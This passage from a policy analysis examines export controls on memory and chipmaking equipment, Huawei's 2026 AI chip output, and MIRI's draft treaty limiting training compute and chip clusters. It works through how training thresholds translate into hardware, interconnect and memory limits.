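For a conventional DRAM cell, the new limit on cell area is almost the same as the old limit of an 18-nanometre half-pitch. Such a cell occupies six times the square of the half-pitch, which at 18 nanometres is 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres. A more compact cell occupies four times the square, or 0.0016 square micrometres at a half-pitch of 20 nanometres, so it fell outside the old definition but meets the new one. The density limit can also cover stacks of older memory. Eight layers at 0.1 gigabits per square millimetre each reach 0.8 together, well over the limit.

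The change in what is measured created a risk of error, because the rule defines density in gigabits but its explanatory note specifies measurement in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified parts of the rule six weeks later.

The same rule added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The rule sorts much of the equipment into two main tiers. Exporters generally need a licence to send tools used only for advanced chips to anywhere in China. Tools also useful for older chips face narrower controls, aimed mainly at named companies. Some kinds of tool appear in both tiers, at different levels of precision.

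| Step in the factory | Tool | Advanced chips only | Also useful for older chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography (printing the pattern) | Nanoimprint machines, which stamp the pattern | Layers align to within 1.5 nanometres | 1.5 to 4.0 nanometres |
| Deposition (adding thin films) | Machines that coat the inside of DRAM capacitors | Holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide | More than 50 times |
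| Etching (removing material) | Machines that cut holes for DRAM capacitors | No entry in this rule | Holes more than 30 times as deep as wide and under 40 nanometres across |
| Packaging (joining chips) | Machines that etch holes for vertical wiring through a stack | Holes at least 10 times as deep as wide, cut at more than 7 micrometres per minute | No entry in this rule |

Most of these figures follow from the shape of the product. As memory cells shrink, the capacitor that holds each bit must become narrower and deeper, so making advanced memory requires tools that can coat deep, narrow holes. The figure of 200 corresponds to three-dimensional DRAM, so the drafters were anticipating chips that manufacturers were still developing.

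The etching speed in the packaging entry is a weaker criterion. Etching a hole 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes at the listed rate and a little over eight minutes at 6 micrometres per minute. A factory could make the same HBM with the slower tools and would need only about a sixth more tools to match the output. The listed rate therefore identifies tools that suit mass production, a weakness it shares with the old minimum flow for centrifuge feed equipment.

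It is harder to decide which lithography equipment to control. The most advanced machines print with extreme ultraviolet light, but a factory can make advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet machines by printing one layer in several passes. The passes have to line up almost perfectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore also listed instruments that measure alignment to better than 0.5 nanometres, software that divides a pattern into several passes, and products that make the older machines more productive. A proposal in Congress would restrict many of the older machines themselves, and the Dutch government is resisting it, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

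The two American tiers resemble the missile regime's division between dedicated production facilities and machines with civil uses. But a mould for a rocket motor case is specific to a weapon, while an advanced chip tool has uses beyond weapons and AI. The same lithography machine can print processors for phones and for data centres, so controlling it holds back a country's whole advanced chip industry. The American rules also reach many tools made abroad, on the grounds that they contain chips made with American technology, while the missile regime relies on each member to control its own exports.

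### Chinese memory and chips in 2026

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its production is a good test of whether these inputs are hard to replace. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s in arithmetic performance. That is less than 4% of the estimated 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. HBM limits Huawei's output, and most of its chips this year don't use Chinese HBM.

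| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, including HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI warns that the mix is uncertain and calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. Other evidence also suggests that memory is the constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese processor manufacturer, would have enough capacity to stop being the bottleneck. In contrast, Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reported that the memory maker CXMT was planning to produce HBM3E, a recent generation, although only 20% to 30% of its output worked. In late November, Downing (2026),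 in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If so, even an estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high.

The Ascend 950PR is the best evidence against treating HBM as indispensable. Its memory bandwidth is 1,600 GB/s, less than half of an H100's, but Huawei designed it for prefill, where slow memory reduces performance least. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has 4,000 GB/s and suits decode. A designer can therefore work around an HBM shortage for prefill, but the resulting chip is less versatile.

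A chipmaker far behind Nvidia can still supply enough chips to train a large model. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM have roughly the arithmetic throughput of 120,000 H100s. Used together at 40% utilisation for 90 days, they would perform about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In practice, many customers share the chips, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia's. Still, the memory control limits China's total computing capacity far more effectively than it limits the size of a single training run.

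Epoch AI expects Huawei's shortage of HBM to ease as Chinese production grows. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory to grow from about 3 times to 9 times, largely because Huawei cannot use the most advanced manufacturing processes. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would still be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Controls on lithography will therefore probably matter for longer than controls on HBM, although the HBM controls had a quicker effect.

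Huawei is responding to the lithography controls by stacking processors, so that two layers of older transistors fit in the area of one. It plans to do this in phone chips first and in AI chips from 2030. Stacking large, hot processors is much harder than stacking memory, and three or more layers would require more of the etching and deposition tools that the United States controls. But most of the machines that align and bond two layers are outside the export controls. At Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

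## A draft treaty that derives a cluster limit from a training limit

Unlike the American rules on AI chips, memory and data centres, a draft treaty of November 2025 contains a calculation that starts from a dangerous AI system. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, begin with a limit on training compute and work out how many chips an owner may keep without inspectors watching them. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues describe their figures as best guesses.

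### The aim and the authors' view of the risk

The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people can do so safely, which its authors think could take decades. They define superintelligence as an AI whose thinking is so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe that developers do not know how to give such a system goals compatible with human survival, and that human extinction is a plausible result if anyone builds one with present methods.

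Experts disagree widely about this. In a 2023 survey that the authors cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The authors argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt. Some people who share their concern oppose a ban on AI research because it would also slow safety research, which benefits from studying capable models. The authors accept that their plan would mean giving up useful AI and that governments do not yet support it.

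The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections and update the definitions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The missile and nuclear regimes have no comparable emergency procedure.

### Three limits on training

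The draft sets three system thresholds, all in total operations:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report a training run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, the draft prohibits further training of an existing model.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it prohibits training altogether, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

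Developers count the operations they perform or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers does not lower the count.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limits are set in operations. The authors would rather limit what a model can do, but developers find that out only after training it, which may be too late. They can estimate the number of operations beforehand, and inspectors can check the estimate against the chips.

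MIRI based the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on existing models rather than on a dangerous capability, because nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take. It looked at models that were close to the leading ones in 2025 and that it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. It set the limit a little below these two, partly because training methods would improve before any treaty took effect. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about a million dollars.

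The drafters of this treaty based the 10²⁴ training limit only on a record of models that had not caused a catastrophe, whereas the founders of the missile regime could start from the weight of a warhead and the distances in the Middle East. MIRI calls the choice of 10²⁴ a gamble, and everything derived from that number is subject to the same uncertainty, however exact the later arithmetic.

### From 10²⁴ operations to 16 chips

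An inspector cannot tell from a chip how much computation a training run used, so the draft also limits how much hardware may stay unsupervised. States must move every "covered chip cluster" into declared facilities and let inspectors monitor it. A cluster is covered if its combined processing rate exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, or a TPP of 253,184. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and so are not covered, but adding a third in the same building brings all three under the rule. The American limit of November 2026 on computing for Chinese customers is about 47 times higher.

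Scher and colleagues connect the two limits with the formula for training compute. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic.

1. Sixteen H100s perform 16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.
2. They reach 10²² FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
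3. They reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred times as long, which is two years.

With 16-bit arithmetic, both times would double.

The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore pass the reporting threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. MIRI notes that a two-year run would be unprecedented and that somebody might notice it. The draft does not explain why two years is long enough, and the number of chips allowed depends directly on that choice. A minimum of one year would allow 32 H100s, and a minimum of five years would allow about six.

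The cluster limit does much less to enforce the two lower thresholds. Sixteen H100s reach the 10²³ limit on further training in 73 days. For even 10²² FLOP to take two years, the cluster limit would have to be 0.16 of an H100. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a limit that low would cover many home computers. The authors accept some unreported training at this scale because models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

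### Other reasons for choosing 16

MIRI wanted a limit that ordinary people would not exceed by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that much hardware. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect some academic researchers. They could keep their chips but might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

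Inspectors also have to find the clusters. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. States would have 120 days to register their clusters, and could use compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with technicians who build data centres. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner could not remove chips from the register by declaring them scrap.

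A low training limit calls for a small cluster limit, but a large one would be better for hobbyists and inspectors. The authors say they chose 16 chips partly because a lower limit would be harder to enforce, though they add that it might have to fall to 8. MIRI concedes that even a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

### The link and memory figures

Under the draft's cluster limit, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if a network lets them work on a job together.

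The second condition is a component threshold like those in the computer controls of the 1990s. It equals about 3.1 GB/s, less than half a per cent of the 900 GB/s at which an H100 exchanges data with its neighbours. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the speed was chosen to be below that of the links in AI hardware but above that of almost any internet connection outside a data centre. The threshold separates data centres from homes fairly well, but it was not calculated from the amount of data that a prohibited training run has to move.

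The third condition has no minimum speed, so unlike the 1990s rules, it counts computers on an office network together if they share a job. The 25 Gbit/s figure in the second condition is still useful because an inspector can apply it just by measuring the links, whereas applying the third requires showing what the machines were doing. British customs officers could similarly check an inverter's frequency without knowing who wanted it.

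A cluster is also covered if its accelerators have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each. MIRI added this limit after modelling showed that a limit on processing rate alone left a gap. It matters most for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Nvidia's H20 has 96 GB, so an owner could keep 13 of them outside supervision but not 14. The limit concerns memory capacity, whereas the American entry for HBM concerns bandwidth.

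### No line between AI chips and other chips

The draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed mainly for AI, then adds that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. According to a note, an annex would have to define the term more precisely. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and they decline to rely on one. If a set of chips could train or run AI and exceeds the cluster limit, inspectors must monitor it.

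In the missile regime's terms, this replaces "designed or modified" with "usable in" and relies on a performance threshold to keep ordinary goods out. Unlike the American rules, it does not use marketing to identify gaming chips. But it also covers many machines that nobody bought for AI. An RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of 5,285, so 48 of them in one building exceed the limit. On a literal reading, a large gaming café would have to register. The draft's examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", and many supercomputers are used to forecast weather or simulate materials.

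The proposal allows for some of this by letting inspectors treat facilities differently according to how likely they are to be used for AI. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. That may be necessary to get the great powers to sign, but inspectors would do less physical inspection at some of the sites a rival would most want to see.

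Several other definitions also await an annex, including the list of chipmaking equipment, the meaning of a chip production facility and the methods for monitoring one. The paper compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also left the details of inspections to later agreements. The comparison is fair but not entirely encouraging, because suppliers took until 1984 to agree on a detailed list of centrifuge parts. This draft would give states 120 days to consolidate their chips, so they would need most of the annex on the day the treaty took effect.

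### Chip factories and HBM production

Article VI of the draft extends the controls from clusters to production. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. They would monitor the production of HBM and processors, then the testing, packaging and assembly of finished chips. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap annual production to keep countries from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

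The article treats sales of equipment more strictly than sales of chips.

| Buyer | AI chips | Equipment for making AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the agreement | Tracked, with approval presumed | No presumption, and the whole Executive Council must agree |
| Anyone else | Refusal presumed | Refusal presumed |

Scher and colleagues give the same kind of reason that could explain the missile regime's ban on exporting rocket factories. An AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones for much longer. They are especially worried about a country that joins the treaty, builds its own chip industry with imported machines and then withdraws.

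The plan depends on only a few companies making the important inputs. According to the paper, Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and two or three companies dominate HBM. China has its own emerging supply chain, but this is less of an obstacle to the treaty than to American export controls because China would be one of the two founding members, provided that the Chinese government admits inspectors to its factories.

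Inspectors in a factory would still have to tell AI chips from processors for phones and laptops. The authors suggest looking for a large amount of HBM and for circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, though they expect designs to change. Both signs are already imperfect. Huawei's Ascend 950PR is an AI chip without HBM, and Intel now builds matrix circuits into general-purpose processors. Misclassifying a chip would matter less within the agreement than outside it, since members may trade other advanced chips freely. For sales to non-members, the draft avoids the problem by requiring authorisation for every chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better, whatever its purpose.

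### Whether 64 chips would be safe

In an online discussion of the draft, one reader argued that a limit of 16 H100s was too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and none had caused a catastrophe. With 16-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 1,980 years to match one of these runs. The reader allowed for training methods ten times as efficient, which reduces the time to 198 years, and proposed that 50 years would be a sufficient barrier, which permits about 64 H100s.

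The authors replied that most of the disagreement came from the training limit, because the reader used a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP. They added that developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed. Under the draft's assumptions, 64 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months.

Both sides use the same formula, but they disagree about whether the safety record of past models is good evidence about future ones. The reader is right that models trained with hundreds of times more than 10²⁴ FLOP are evidence, and 10²⁴ looks very cautious beside them. But those models were trained with the methods of their day. MIRI cites an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If that is right, the reader's tenfold allowance would last about two years.

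Raising the limit to 64 would also do little to help inspectors detect clusters, because both figures are below the 100 chips at which the authors expect detection to become quite difficult. The main benefit would be to spare more universities and small companies from supervision.

### The limit covers training but not use

The calculation behind the 16-chip limit assumes that the danger comes from training new models. An owner with 1,280 GB of accelerator memory could still run a very large existing model. At 8 bits per parameter, that memory holds up to 1.28 trillion parameters, or somewhat fewer because working data also takes up space.

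Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. They acknowledge that if somebody trained a model that was dangerous to run, inspectors would also have to control its use, with more invasive methods. *The Closing Window* (2026), which uses the draft as its template for restraining AI, says that states would then have to consolidate and monitor even small clusters that could run such a model. The 16-chip limit could therefore become too high even if the training threshold stayed the same. Developers have released much more capable models since August 2025, so a negotiator would have to reassess what existing models can do before relying on that limit.

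### How the draft compares with other proposals

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) classify the verification measures in eight publications on international AI agreements. They examine whether a given threshold can be enforced, without taking a position on where it should be. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from prohibited uses, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips.

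Four of the eight publications set a limit on training: the MIRI draft and three 2025 proposals, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The last column of the table uses the 50% utilisation assumed in the MIRI draft.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Clusters regulated above | Time for a cluster at that limit to reach prohibited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | 2 years |
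| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | Not applicable |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100s | About 630 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s | About 63 years |

The MIRI draft has the strictest limits on both training and clusters, but by far the smallest margin between them. Its training limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, while its cluster limit is only about 60 times lower. To match Aguirre's margin of 63 years, the draft would have to require monitoring of anything above half an H100. It is hard to make a hardware threshold as cautious as a very low training threshold, because the hardware threshold soon covers ordinary hardware.

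Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds fall. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s the equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The estimate that detection becomes feasible at about 10,000 H100s rests on this single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

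In 1995, Goodman's team looked for a computer threshold above the machines that could not be controlled and below the dangerous ones. The draft's figures do not allow a threshold of that kind. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. A 16-chip limit therefore has to depend on records and informants much more than on satellites.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Any they miss will gradually wear out, but for the first few years the agreement would be no more reliable than that initial search.

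## Calculating chip, interconnect and memory entries from a training threshold

MIRI's draft treaty derives a limit for clusters but not for individual chips, and it takes its interconnect and memory figures from hardware already on sale. A control list needs figures for components, and one worked example can test how many of those figures can be derived from a training threshold.

### A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days

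California's SB 53 applies to developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, these developers must publish a report on each such model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not regulate hardware. The legislature found that models from smaller companies might also pose catastrophic risks in future, so it did not treat 10²⁶ as the point where danger begins. The figure is still a useful starting point because it is in force and developers do exceed it. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

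Suppose a developer wants to finish such a run in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Both numbers are assumptions, but ordinary ones. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100s, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and 40% is the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues give for language models. The hardware follows in four steps:

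1. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilisation, the chips do as much work as they would in 3,110,400 seconds at full speed.
2. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3,110,400 gives a peak processing rate of about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.
3. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the run needs about 32,500 of them.
4. At a TPP of 15,824 each, those chips have a combined TPP of about 514 million.

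An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. By proportion, a 10²⁶ run would take at least 20,000, and that many H100s at 40% utilisation would finish it in just under five months. The example's figure of 32,500 chips is therefore roughly right. That is less than 0.3% of the world's computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents.

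Nvidia's product page lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. According to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet (2024), starred figures assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the numbers that are zero, and are half as high without it. A drafter who used the advertised figure would wrongly conclude that about 16,250 chips were enough.

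### The same total from many different chips

The 514 million TPP is the total for a cluster. It does not limit any one chip, because ten times as many chips at a tenth of the speed give the same total.

| Chips in the cluster | TPP each chip needs | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51,400 | Nvidia's B200 has about 36,000 |
| 32,500 | 15,800 | An H100 has 15,824 |
| 100,000 | 5,140 | An A100 has 4,992 |
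| 325,000 | 1,580 | A V100, from 2017, has about 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 514 | About a quarter of a V100 |

To get a figure for a single chip, a drafter has to assume the largest number of chips a buyer could assemble. If that number is 100,000, a buyer needs chips of at least 514 million ÷ 100,000, or about 5,100 TPP, to finish the run in 90 days.

This calculation only illustrates the method. US officials did not set their limit of 4,800 this way, and probably took it from Nvidia's A100. That limit is close to the calculated 5,100 by coincidence, and the small difference matters. An A100 would need no licence under an entry of 5,100, even though 100,000 of them would complete the run in 93 days, but the RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of 5,285, would need a licence.

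The ceiling of 100,000 chips is also too low for a large company or a government. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s. Huawei built it with Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which are slower than an H100, so it must contain more than 81,000 of them. Another building, which Epoch AI expects to open in 2028, can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerator cards. At 40% utilisation, the present site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days, though Huawei's less mature software would probably make it slower. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the Huawei site's capacity, which implies well over a million H100-equivalents.

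Using slower chips costs more. Horinger's computing equipment draws an estimated 170 megawatts, roughly twice as much per H100-equivalent as a data centre full of H100s. A chip entry such as the American one therefore makes the run more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

A developer using slower chips needs more of them, which can lower utilisation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled this effect in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. When a training run is divided among more chips, each chip does less of the work, and the total amount of data that the chips exchange grows. Once the links between chips become the bottleneck, utilisation falls with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so using ten times as many chips cuts it by about half. But for a three-month run on H100 clusters, they expect data movement to become a serious problem only above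 about 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of the example. With weaker chips and weaker links, the problem would begin at smaller training runs, but a drafter can't count on it to stop a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The other assumptions matter almost as much as the number of chips. Each row below keeps the ceiling of 100,000.

| Change to the example | Chip entry (TPP) |
|---|---|
| None | 5,140 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 10,290 |
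| Utilisation of 60% | 3,430 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 2,570 |
| Nine months instead of 90 days | 1,710 |
| 60% utilisation, 8-bit numbers and nine months | 570 |

Nine months is a reasonable upper limit on the length of a commercial developer's training run. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to expect that longer runs are not worthwhile, though a government might continue anyway. The table includes an 8-bit row because SB 53, like the EU's guidelines, counts operations regardless of the bit length of the numbers.

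A cautious drafter would choose the last row, because the aim is to make the run impossible even for a patient developer with good software. But an entry at 570 TPP would cover many ordinary graphics cards. An entry at 5,140 would cover fewer of them, but it would prevent the run only if the buyer were hurried or inefficient. The drafter cannot choose between the two figures from the training threshold alone.

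### Why training needs links between copies of a model

The required link speed depends on the size of the model, which 10²⁶ FLOP does not determine either. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the common rule of thumb that a developer gets the best result for a given amount of computing with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Processing each token takes about six operations per parameter, so training a model with N parameters takes about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. Setting this equal to 10²⁶ gives about 913 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

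A single copy of this model would occupy only a small part of the cluster, so the developer runs many copies side by side and gives each one different text. After each batch, each copy calculates a small correction to each of its parameters, called a gradient. The copies then average their corrections and all make the same change. Without this step, the developer would end up with many different models, each trained on a fraction of the text. Because there is one correction for every parameter, each copy has to send and receive about as much data as the model contains.

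When the copies serve users, their parameters stay fixed. Each copy answers questions independently of the others, so only the text of the questions and answers has to pass in and out.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, July 2026) estimates how much more traffic training needs than serving users, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients total 1.34 trillion bytes. A copy of the model that sends and receives this much every 10 seconds averages about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which they round down to 10¹¹. For serving users, they consider a server with 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, which comes to about 1.4 million bytes per second, or roughly 10⁶. Training therefore needs around 100,000 times as much traffic.

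Suppose the 913-billion-parameter model is trained in batches of 16 million tokens, as in part of Meta's training of Llama 3.1. The run then has 1.14 million batches, one every 6.8 seconds. Each copy of the model has to send 1.8 trillion bytes in that time, or about 270 GB/s. If about 180 H100s share a copy, each chip has to send only 1.5 GB/s.

At this average, a server with eight chips would need about 12 GB/s in each direction to exchange gradients, roughly what one 100 Gbit/s Ethernet connection carries. An entry strict enough to prevent copies of the model from exchanging gradients would therefore cover ordinary network equipment, as a strict link entry would have done in the 1990s. Chips that share a copy also exchange intermediate results, which requires much faster links than this, so developers try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside a server.

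### The two-server experiment

A limit on traffic between groups of chips avoids this problem because it restricts how a data centre connects its equipment rather than what a shop may sell. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version by connecting two servers, each with two A100s, over a single 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link and installing software that recorded the traffic every 15 seconds. They then trained two models and used three others to generate text, images and video.

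| Workload | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Answering text requests | Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s |

One of their charts shows training using closer to 1 GB/s, which is still about 100,000 times the traffic for text. They propose a limit of 1 MB/s and report that it would prevent the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. A rough calculation supports this. The gradients of the 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB at two bytes each, so one exchange at 1 MB/s would take more than four hours. The experiment's 400 training steps would take at least 74 days.

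Text traffic stays well below the 1 MB/s limit, but image traffic does not. The 700 KB/s peaks came from just one image request every two seconds. A larger group of chips serving more people would exceed the limit without training anything, so an inspector would need a different limit for each kind of service. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend adjusting limits to the work that a cluster does, but the limits would then depend on the owner's description of that work.

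They are open about other weaknesses:

- They used four chips and small models, while companies serve users with dozens of chips spread over many servers.
- The monitoring software ran on the owner's machines, so an owner could easily falsify the results.
- Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limit, so the rule needs an exception for it.
- They did not test research experiments, which account for much of the chip use at AI companies, or non-AI work such as weather simulation.

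The experiment therefore confirms that training and serving look very different on a small scale, but it is much weaker evidence that 1 MB/s is the right figure for a commercial data centre.

### Keeping groups of chips apart

An earlier proposal, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), uses larger groups. It would let 128 H100s exchange data at full speed but limit the group's connection to all other chips to 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s) in each direction. The draft treaty's link figure, which helps decide whether machines count as one cluster, is 25,000 times this limit.

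The proposed bandwidth limit is based on Llama 3.1 405B because Meta used 128 H100s for each copy of the model during most of its training. Each copy had to send and receive about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. By a deliberately high estimate, a group of the same size would need about 85 KB/s to serve users. The proposed limit is slightly above that, and about a million times lower than ordinary training requires.

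At 125 KB/s, one exchange of gradients would take 75 days. Loading the model onto the chips would take just as long, which would make the data centre useless for serving as well. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest network equipment with a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, for example once every 48 hours. Inspectors and security cameras would check the switch's position without needing access to the owner's software or data.

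Developers can also divide a model by layers, so that one group of chips computes the first layers and passes the results to the next group. This requires much less data transfer than exchanging gradients. But Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model designed for this arrangement could process only 12.5 tokens per second under their limit, compared with about 2.6 million per second during Llama's training.

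A group of 128 H100s can still train a model by itself, but at 40% utilisation it would need about 63 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A drafter could raise the limit tenfold and the run would still take more than six years. The group size that a training threshold permits depends on how long a run the drafter wants to rule out, just as the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips depends on its choice of two years.

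Scher and Thiergart call their figures illustrative and expect anyone setting real ones to consult AI developers. Training methods that need less communication between chips make any interconnect entry less effective. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that some methods reduce this traffic by a factor of a thousand or more.

Reinforcement learning poses a separate difficulty because much of it consists of running the model, which produces little traffic between copies. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that an interconnect limit might not stop it. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about a future in which developers spend most of their computing on generating training data. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards its legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could cross that threshold while doing much of the work in a form that an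 interconnect limit barely affects.

### Memory capacity and memory speed

During training, chips have to store the model's parameters, their latest corrections, and some running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to change each parameter. If all this takes 16 bytes per parameter, the 913-billion-parameter model needs 14.6 trillion bytes, or roughly 15 TB.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so about 180 of them could hold everything. The 32,500 H100s in the example have 2,600 TB in total, nearly 180 times as much as the run needs. The surplus is smaller in practice because the chips also have to hold working data for the text they are processing. A developer who runs many copies of the model needs more memory, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain that each copy can keep its own parameters and store only a portion of the running averages. With about 180 copies, the parameters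 take up about 325 TB at two bytes each, which is an eighth of the memory available.

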